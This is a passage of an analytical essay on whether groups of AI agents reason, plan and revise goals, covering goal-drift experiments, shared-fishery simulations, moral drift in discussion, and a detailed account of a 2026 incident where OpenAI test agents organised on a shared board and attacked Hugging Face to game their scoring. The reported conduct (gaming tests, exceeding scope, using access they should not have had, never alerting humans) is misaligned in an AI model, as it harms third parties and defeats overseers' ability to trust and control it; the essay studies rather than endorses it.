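They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. They then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and asked them to continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model carried on drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

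In a harder version, agents had to reduce emissions first and then switch to pursuing profit after a set point. When other models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had handled the first 32 steps and another 10 after the switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift it inherited. Most of the others spent new money on profitable companies but kept the environmental shares they already held, even though the instructions covered the whole budget. This is probably closer to a partial correction than to a new goal.

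Drift describes the newer models' change in behaviour better than goal revision does. An agent that sold shares in polluters might have been revising its goal, since some of the messages contained real reasons, including reports of heavy metals in groundwater. But the newer models had withstood similar messages when they started from scratch. Their behaviour changed because of a record of someone else giving in, which is not a reason to give up profit.

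Models could also be too rigid. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's instructions after 15 steps from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

A hospital version makes it harder to treat low drift as a good result. Agents had to rank emergency patients in a queue and were told to put insured patients before uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, except the standard Gemini model and the reasoning version of Claude. Without a comparison using irrelevant messages, we can't tell whether the deaths persuaded those two. Most of these agents kept their goal despite a strong reason to change it, though who may overrule such an instruction is a separate question.

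The agents in the experiment worked one after another rather than deciding together. The experiment is still relevant to groups because Carlini's and Cursor's agents also inherited other agents' work. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist inherited drift better. The drift was weaker in the hospital task, where most models recovered after taking over, so the danger depends on the task.

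### Members who put their own role first

Division of labour can also cause goal drift in a team. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In their example, some agents search for the answer to a question and another verifies it. The verifier keeps rejecting the searchers' answer and sending them back, which can turn a success into a failure. Shen and colleagues think the verifier gives too much weight to its own objective of accepting only answers beyond doubt.

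That is plausible, but a verifier with the right priorities would behave the same way if it wrongly believed the answers were weak. One way to check would be to tell it that the answer is 95% certain and that another round would miss the deadline. If it still refused, there would be a problem with its goal, not only its beliefs.

Shen and colleagues' remedy is a separate steering agent that reads the overall goal and watches the others work. It quickly estimates whether stepping in would affect the result and, if so, reasons at greater length about what to do. After training, it raised a five-role team's score by 5.34 points, whereas an untrained version made the team worse. The steering agent can bring a team back to its goal, but it does not revise that goal.

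### Societies that write their own rules

Groups that amend written rules come closer to choosing their own goals. In an early example, Project Sid (2024), the company Altera placed language-model agents in the video game Minecraft under a written tax law. The researchers planted some agents to campaign for or against the tax, and the agents then voted on amendments.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let a group's members propose its rules. Six agents started with no rules. Every 10 turns, each agent could propose up to two, and the group adopted or rejected them by majority vote. In one game, agents put tokens into a common pool, which the game multiplied and shared out equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, a token becomes 1.5 tokens for the group but returns only 0.25 to the agent who gave it. With a multiplier of 0.75, giving leaves the group as a whole worse off.

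The researchers compared these groups with groups that had no rules, and with groups whose rules an automated search had optimised for a multiplier of 1.5. The score combines productivity, survival and harm.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents wrote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

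The rules from the search told agents to contribute all their tokens and punish anyone who didn't, which became harmful when contributing was no longer worthwhile. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the rules agents write themselves follow the incentives. However, the score of groups without rules rose even more as the multiplier fell, so much of the adjustment came from agents' individual choices. The multiplier stayed the same within each run, so the experiment shows that different groups write suitable rules for different conditions, but not that a group will change its rules when conditions change.

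In 30 runs across three environments, the agents never proposed costly punishment, in which a member pays to penalise another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to sanction fellow members. But one rule the agents wrote set a 5% penalty for low contributions, so they were not against all sanctions.

### Voting on who has to leave

The most revealing experiment gives a group a goal it cannot reach. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and the fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. The agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal and previews its effects, and laws that win a majority vote stay in force.

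When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws survived without starvation in 75.0% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that couldn't. The difference is suggestive but was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so the agents can take only 28 units per round without depleting it, which is enough to feed four of the five. A group must then draw on savings, exile someone or let someone starve.

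| Harshest version | Runs that ended without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote with 100 units in a treasury | 27.5% |

Groups often proposed exiling a member but rarely approved it. Across all the versions with ordinary majority voting, laws whose preview named an agent to be exiled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these passed. In the two best conditions, all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five.

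Rehm then held a law fixed and changed only how voters saw it, which is close to the first section's test for goal revision. One law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal was deferred to a possible future crisis. Showing voters the full code didn't close the gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words. The result depended heavily on presentation, though a delay might be a good reason to vote yes, because the crisis may never come.

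In a related test, Rehm added a short note to the ballot. Explaining that the lake could not support everyone hardly changed the votes, but a sentence about what agents should care about could raise approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agents still took the facts into account. When fish were plentiful, approval of self-removal was nearly the same whichever of the main notes they read, and the notes made a large difference only when someone had to be removed. It seems that the agents took a priority from the person who wrote the note, such as the good of the community, and then worked out for themselves what it required.

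### Has any group revised a final goal for reasons?

None of these cases convincingly shows a group revising its goals. Rehm's groups with extended reasoning come closest, because some of them responded to scarcity by giving up on keeping everyone. If keeping all five members was their final goal, they revised it for a good reason. But their behaviour also fits having aimed all along for the community to last 12 rounds, with exile as a new means to that end.

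A sceptic could say that this ambiguity is unavoidable. A reason to change a goal has to appeal to something the group already cares about, and we can always call that its real final goal. If the reservoir team votes to protect the fish, the sceptic can say that it must already have cared about the river.

This argument would also imply that people never revise their final goals, which is hard to believe. People care about many things they haven't ranked, and a conflict can lead them to rank those things for the first time. An AI group could do the same if its instructions left the question open. For example, the reservoir team's instructions might mention only farmers and floods. If evidence of dying fish led the team to add the river to its goals, and the team passed the first section's test for goal revision, we could reasonably say that the group had revised a final goal, unless a single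 agent working alone would have done the same.

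## Did the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident think and plan as a group?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found that they could use a shared software service as a message board. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to cheat on the tests.

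Nobody had set these agents up as a team, so no developer had chosen an orchestrator or written rules for working together. That makes the incident unusually interesting evidence about group reasoning, although it was not an experiment and had no control group.

### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, a kind of record that researchers who study bees or companies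 don't have.

The investigation was also narrow, covering only 7 to 13 July and seven agreed questions. These left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

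Wijk and colleagues found that their AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They worry that the analysts' summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, which is a serious problem for judging whether the group could think. They also couldn't run tests on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

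### How the agents organised themselves

In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for help with an impossible task. Such tasks were common. The benchmark's creators estimate that agents can't attack 30–40% of the target programs in the intended way. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that 93% of the discussion on the board concerned the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

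About ten hours after the first message, a new agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. PHASEONE[big] thought too many agents were doing the same work. It divided the work into parallel projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them on to others.

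Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more important. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Even at the high end, the group had influential coordinators but no single leader.

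The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. A shared resource could have an owner, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO and STOP to block an action. In one case, a file that agent B was responsible for disappeared, and B did not answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write the file. D looked at how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

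The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Agents also ignored HOLDs and overwrote each other's work.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers for this, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer hesitated to give up its remaining budget but seems to have gone ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise and said the result could help hundreds.

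### Did the group plan ahead?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as "days of sustained, coordinated work". This alone is weak evidence of foresight, because Carlini's compiler team also worked for days, mostly by fixing the next obvious problem.

The risky experiments are better evidence. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own test, and its experiment has a 5% chance of showing 300 others how to pass theirs. If the agent runs the experiment, the group loses 0.02 expected passes and gains 15. An agent with a good chance of passing has more to lose, so recruiters should look for volunteers with little budget left, and they usually did.

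The agents themselves made similar comparisons. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment was preparing to run an ambitious version just before it finished. It cancelled after judging that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own result. Another agent, which had a very large budget, worried that it would be throwing away its chances. It agreed only after others urged it to and it concluded that its chances were probably near zero anyway.

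These agents individually had foresight, because they compared predictions before they acted. The group seems to have had some too, since a recruiter knew what an experiment might teach the others, a volunteer knew its own prospects, and they could use both when they decided together. This is fairly close to the first section's example of a team whose members each hold part of the information needed for a long-term choice. But PHASEONE[big] set many of the priorities, and it might have made similar plans if its helpers had been ordinary programs.

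The group's forecasts were sometimes poor. The agents' working environments occasionally crashed, and several agents tried to predict when the next crash would come. One measured the interval between two waves of crashes, assumed it would repeat, and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the predicted wave never came. The agents quickly corrected some other bad forecasts, and one set up an automatic log to find out how the crashes worked.

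At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which might suggest that the planning depended on a few agents.

But so many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment that the fall would have been large even if coordinators didn't matter. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs. The attack had also produced nothing useful for passing the tests, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, a different agent was coordinating part of the work. The group had also kept going after its founder handed over a few days earlier, so it could replace at least some of its planners.

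An experiment could settle this by stopping only the coordinators in some groups and the same number of randomly chosen members in others. If long projects ended only in the groups whose coordinators were stopped, that would mean the coordinators do most of the planning.

It is also hard to tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction, according to the investigators. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running lone agent of similar ability probably could not have. For example, a lone agent can't benefit from an experiment that ends its own run. But by 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to get the passes they wanted.

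### Did the agents deliberate about the attack?

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part anyway, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that the attack could work.

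That rise could have come from agents weighing the evidence or from conformity, because an early success is evidence that a plan may work and also attracts other agents. The investigators had an AI analyst examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the tests, or reaching it | 97 |
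| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents had some idea of what the attack might achieve, so they weren't just following orders. But Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something interesting.

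The agents gave reasons for joining the attack, but the reasons against it had little effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". Neither reason bears on whether the attack was in scope. Gizmodo compares the agents to people swept up in a mob.

A few agents did refuse. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. In a passage that *Deviant Machines* quotes from OpenAI's report, another called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Neither refusal seems to have led other agents to refuse. Another agent declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using access it should not have had. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead,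 as if the other agents were the proper authority.

One objection did change a decision. An agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it has the same name as the one whose discoveries had made the attack possible.

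This is the best evidence that the group could deliberate, but the first agent already had doubts and had invited a veto. It might have obeyed a veto given without a reason. The veto also stopped only one email, and the agents never voted on the attack itself.

Researchers could apply the first section's test for deliberation to a harmless version of this choice. They would compare how several unexplained refusals and one careful argument against joining each affect whether agents join.

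### What did the group value?

The agents seemed to share a standard that went beyond their individual tasks. They often ranked actions by how much they would help their "peers" or the "collective", and they applied this standard to opportunities nobody had listed in advance, such as building a tool that only other agents would use. This is some evidence of value representation under the first section's test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) adds that the agents did not free-ride and were often eager to join one of the open projects.

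However, the standard was narrow, because the board's rules mostly covered who could change a shared resource and when, not whether a project was right. One agent used a rule for avoiding collisions to decide what was permissible. It noticed that nobody had posted a HOLD on some credentials it had found, and reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to.

We also don't know whether this concern for peers would have shaped choices in other settings. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced parts of the incident, added a line to the agents' instructions saying that they had learned in training to collaborate effectively. The agents then contacted other agents much more often. This resembles the test suggested in the first section, editing a line to see whether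 choices change, but it tested only whether agents would seek help, not whether they would make sacrifices.

### Quick changes of subgoal, but not of aim

The group could change direction within hours. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. PHASEONE[big] hoped the attack would reveal a connection to the machines that ran the tests, and assigned agents to look for one. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest. In both cases the group changed its subgoals in response to evidence, faster than most human organisations could.

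A larger change took place over the first two days. At first, most messages were about finding valid solutions to the tasks, although the agents weren't supposed to work together on them. By 10 July, a majority were about getting passes without valid solutions. The agents had a reason for the change, since many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, but they should have stopped and said so instead of faking success.

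Under the theory of joint persistent goals, described in the previous section, the agents could have dropped a task once they all believed it was impossible. They dropped the task but kept the aim of passing. Arguably, passing had been their real goal from the start and solving the task was only a means to it. In that case, the group neither drifted from its final goal nor revised it. If they began with the goal they were given, to solve the task in the permitted way, then they replaced it with a worse one. That is hard to call goal revision, even though they could explain the change.

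On either account, the agents gave their final aim very little scrutiny. They argued about which project would help most and who should risk a run. The investigators describe no project to examine whether getting a pass on an impossible task was worthwhile. Individual agents raised doubts about particular actions, but the group did not take up these doubts.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had a general way to produce the right answer to their tasks. They didn't think this was enough, because the instructions told them to use a specific method. The paper describing the benchmark also led them to expect that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained any other way.

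OpenAI had not implemented that check. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent could have got an undeserved pass just by submitting the answer. Much of the group's effort therefore went into defeating a check that didn't exist, and defeating it was most of the motive for the attack. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI called this "a failed metagame" and that most of the agents already had the correct answer.

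The belief was reasonable given what the agents had read, but the group was wrong to treat it as settled and rely on it so heavily. A thousand agents that believe something because they all read the same paper provide no more evidence for it than one agent. The belief then spread further through the board. The founder described the scorer as strict in its first notes to PHASEONE[big], and new arrivals learned from the others that having seen the answer in the wrong way had already "poisoned" their chances.

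The belief was hard to test. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. The group recognised this problem, and several of its risky experiments tried to learn more about the scorer. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The investigators did not find out how the last and most ambitious attempt went, and they did not closely study what agents submitted at the end of their runs. Some agents may have passed without the group learning of it.

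The error doesn't show that the group was unable to plan, since people also make elaborate plans on false assumptions, and most of the agents' projects made sense if the check existed. But it shows that the group's size helped little. The group had more than a thousand members to work on its projects, and apparently none of them had the job of questioning the assumption behind most of those projects.

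### One mind, a society or many copies?

Observers have disagreed about what kind of thing the group was. Some have been tempted to treat it as one mind, partly because the agents wrote about a "collective" and called themselves "we". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that this group identity could have spread through the board. An agent that others treat as part of a swarm may begin to see itself that way, and then treat other agents the same way.

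The agents' use of "we" is poor evidence that they thought as a group. The agent that founded the board used "we" in its private reasoning before it had posted any messages to other agents. The agents also had to persuade, correct and thank each other, and some weighed their own prospects against the group's. A single mind in charge would not have needed some agents to recruit others. A model that treats the group as one decision-maker might still predict some of what it did, such as the rush to join the attack, but would not easily account for the agents that refused or withdrew.

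Mother Jones reports that David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, called the agents a "complex mini-society of AIs". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy with its own management rules. Both descriptions fit the division of labour, the handover and D's use of precedent. A few agents even traded favours. But people in a human society have different interests and experiences, whereas nearly all of these agents were copies of one model with similar tasks.

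That suggests a third possibility, that similar models responded alike to similar situations. At least one other board had started about five hours before the main one, and its users and the main board's founder found different ways to do much the same thing. OpenAI had erased an even earlier board when it rebuilt the software service on 6 July. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) notes that, in OpenAI's account, such communication "usually" began when agents were storing notes for themselves. An agent will probably understand notes by a copy of itself easily, and these agents quickly made sense of messages that would baffle an outsider.

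Research published since the investigation mostly supports this explanation for how such groups start. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers gave half of a group of agents tasks they could not finish. One configuration line listing a shared board was enough for the agents to start coordinating on it. But the replication reproduced only the first step of the incident, in which stuck agents ask for help, not the attack or the elaborate organisation.

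*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied other agents from OpenAI's testing system, which had left messages on public wikis while answering timed questions. It modelled each kind of choice the agents made with a very simple rule and attributed the group's behaviour largely to copying. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the spread of such behaviour to an epidemic, but warns that researchers can't tell how agents came to converge on one board from the convergence alone.

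The explanations are hard to separate because more than one can apply to the spread of a single idea, such as the mailbox on the Hugging Face board. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. The next day, a third agent deliberately copied the design of an existing mailbox. The similarity of the models explains why the first two agents had the same idea, while the third adopted it through social influence.

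A similar mixture most plausibly explains the whole incident. The agents' shared training and tasks probably explain why they sought each other out and why so many made the same mistake. They explain less well why one agent became a coordinator, another waited for a countdown to finish, and a volunteer kept a promise it regretted. Those actions depended on what particular agents had written to each other, so the group had at least the beginnings of a society.

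Researchers could test whether the agents thought and planned as a group by replaying the same situation with the messages removed, with messages from a different group, or with several kinds of model sharing one message board. If the agents made the same choices whatever they read, the group would be little more than many copies acting in parallel. However, the original model has been deactivated, so researchers would have to use other models, which might behave differently.

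## Why can a capable group act unwisely?

The Hugging Face agents all held the same false belief, so they put a great deal of skill into defeating a check that didn't exist. But a group can also go wrong when its members have the facts right and each acts sensibly. Bostrom's distinction between solving problems and getting the important things right allows for such a group but doesn't explain how it would arise. Each member might gain from something that harms the group, or the members' values might shift while they talk. They might also divide up the work so that nobody is responsible for a value each would have respected when working alone.

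### Five agents and a lake

Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 fish. Each month they all fish at the same time, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100. If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 double to 100, and the agents can repeat this forever. If each takes 12 every month, the fish soon run out.

| Month | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | After doubling |
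|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40, although the agents want 60 | 0 | 0 |

Over a year, agents who take 10 a month catch 120 fish each. Agents who take 12 catch an average of 32.

Each agent still has an incentive to take 12. If one agent does so for a month while the others take 10, it gains 2 fish. The lake then refills only to 96, so the group has to catch 4 fewer fish the next month to get it back to 100. If all five share that loss equally, the greedy agent loses 0.8 of a fish and comes out 1.2 ahead, while each of the others is 0.8 behind. If all five take 12, each gains 2 fish, but the group then has to catch 20 fewer the next month, or 4 fewer each. Everyone ends up 2 fish worse off than if they had all taken 10.

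The temptation can disappear if the agents can see what each of them took and expect the others to respond to overfishing by overfishing too. A selfish agent may then do better by sticking to 10. Better forecasting doesn't remove the temptation, just as it didn't for the fishing crews in the earlier discussion of markets.

### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned this fishery into a simulation called GovSim. They also used the same arithmetic to simulate shepherds who share a pasture and factory owners who pollute a shared river. Five copies of a language model choose their harvests privately, see what everybody took, and then talk. Each of fifteen models played each scenario five times, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months.

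GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the other models never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The temptation to take 12 fish instead of 10 explains little of this overfishing. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month caught 20 fish each out of a possible 120, which makes sense for a selfish agent only if it expects the others to empty the lake anyway. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models individually how much they would harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Many of the agents probably failed to work out what would happen next. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also suggests that the agents may have been unable to predict the long-term consequences of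 their actions.

Piatti and colleagues then tried an old idea from moral philosophy, judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They told each agent, through a note added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource lasted about four months longer.

This is a large improvement, but the reason for it is uncertain. The note told the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it. An experiment could test this by giving one set of agents only that number and asking another set only to imagine everyone acting as they do.

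A different experiment is better evidence about incentives. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the harvests became much less equal. In one run, though, the newcomer took a large harvest at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

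In Rehm's 2026 fishery, described earlier, groups without laws failed to avoid starvation in nearly half of runs, even when fish were plentiful. The rules differ too much from GovSim's for a direct comparison, but these failures suggest that at least some recent agents still struggle to manage a shared lake.

### Harm without a culprit

If an agent overfishes because of the incentives, replacing it with another agent may change nothing. Critch makes a much broader version of this argument in his March 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* continues in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts. His most obvious examples are wars and economies.

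The essay tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until their network needs nothing from companies outside it. Competition pushes each company to produce as much as it can, and one that held back would presumably lose business to the rest. Someone who examined the companies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

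One objection to Critch's argument is that the shareholders don't want to die. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it is hard to say when it would start using resources in a way that threatened their lives. But the shareholders of one company might want every company to slow down and still have no reason to slow down alone, just as each agent at the lake would like all five to take 10. They would have a good reason to seek an agreement, though, so Critch's argument is much stronger where the agents can't make and keep agreements.

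The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can often share fisheries, forests, pastures and water supplies without overusing them, work for which she shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a centuries-old rule allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. This limited the herd without anyone having to calculate how much grass the pasture could spare. Piatti and colleagues also point out that people develop such rules without a central designer.

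Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that people who share a resource are bound to destroy it, but it only partly answers Critch. Törbel's villagers knew one another, could count each other's cows and could keep outsiders off the pasture, while companies in a worldwide market may not be able to do any of these things. And some of the communities Ostrom studied failed. Still, Törbel's rule outlasted many generations of villagers, so a good rule can persist regardless of who takes part, just as a bad incentive can.

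Like the villagers, GovSim's agents could see how much each of them took and talk about it. Talking helped, since without the discussions the four most successful models overused the resource by 22%. But the agents rarely enforced anything. They used over half of their messages to negotiate and almost all the rest to share information. Only about 1% were used to punish others or excuse their own behaviour. So little enforcement may be enough when everybody wants to cooperate, but it gives a group little protection against a newcomer that doesn't.

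### Values that shift during a discussion

The agents at the lake keep the same goals throughout, but agents who discuss right and wrong may come to approve of something that each of them would have rejected at the start.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, on moral dilemmas. A *utilitarian* judges an action by how much good it does overall, even if it harms someone. In the *personal* dilemmas, a person does the harm directly, such as by pushing one man to his death to save five others. In the *impersonal* ones, the harm is less direct, such as by flipping a switch. The models rated how acceptable each decision was from 1 to 7.

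Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Finally, each copy gave a rating in private.

The discussions made agents more willing to accept direct harm. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect for personal dilemmas was 0.594, which means that discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by

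e^0.594 ≈ 1.8.

If lone agents rated a harmful action 5 or higher 30% of the time, they would do so about 44% of the time after a discussion. The effect over all the dilemmas was 0.31, with no significant change for the impersonal ones. All six models shifted, with effects ranging from 1.65 for Gemma 3 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted only in groups of three.

One transcript shows such a shift. Two agents discuss whether it is acceptable for a parent to choose one child to bring to an enemy doctor, who says he will otherwise kill both children in experiments. The agents' ratings start at 2 and rise to 6, and one agent goes up to 7 in private.

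The first agent made a serious argument for choosing in its opening message, that refusing condemns both children, but still gave a 2. In many of the later messages, the agents praise the previous message, repeat its points and add vaguer ideas, such as "moral resilience". The ratings therefore rose a lot with very little new argument, which looks more like drift than deliberation, although a single transcript can't show how common this is.

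Agents that have emptied a lake by overfishing can all regret it, but these agents stood by their conclusion even when they believed nobody else would see it. They would have objected to it only before the discussion. A higher rating is not necessarily a mistake, since thoughtful people disagree about these dilemmas and human groups shift in the same direction.

Still, there are reasons to doubt that the groups were simply reasoning better. Research on people suggests that human groups shift because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no such consistent pattern across the six models. They report that groups of Llama 3.3 agents even became more favourable to some decisions that a utilitarian would reject because they had the worst overall outcomes.

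The presence of other agents may not be the cause of the higher ratings either. A lone agent wrote one answer, while an agent in a group wrote one in every round and then another in private. A single agent that kept rereading and extending its own argument might raise its rating too.

### Do shared goals come apart?

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue more generally that agents with the same stated goal can diverge as they interact, because of small differences in their rewards, data or reasoning shortcuts. Over time, the group may begin to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, such as reaching agreement among its members or avoiding visible conflict.

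That would fit the transcript about the two children, in which each agent seems quick to agree with the other. But the claim is conceptual. Bisconti and colleagues call their classification of risks preliminary and leave experiments for later work.

Their proposed measure of goal drift also needs refining, because it doesn't distinguish drift from goal revision. It tracks how far a group's behaviour has moved from its original objectives after a long period of interaction, so a group that changed its goal for a good reason would score as badly as one that forgot what it was doing.

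### AI organisations and single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Anthropic, tested whether a model behaves less ethically in a group than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave 12 tasks to single agents and to *AI organisations*, in which copies of the same model have different roles and work towards a common goal. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client, and each was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In the other two, a software team had to build a product. In every task, the client or company could benefit from unethical behaviour.

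In one consultancy task, a bank wants to make its consumer loans 25% more profitable. It mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and members of minorities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed a fairer plan. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents proposed focusing on areas where households earned less than $45,000. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, which led mainly to a recommendation that the bank prepare documents to defend itself against regulators.

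Other AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Over the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations. This was partly because single agents refused more often and refusals scored very well. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The organisations scored higher on business value.

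Human raters, who didn't know which system had written each proposal, also judged the organisations' proposals to be less ethical than those of single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the way organisations divide their work. An agent whose whole job is to project revenue tends to ignore an ethical limit unless somebody writes it into the agent's instructions, whereas a single agent sees the entire request. Agents also often ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those with no objection.

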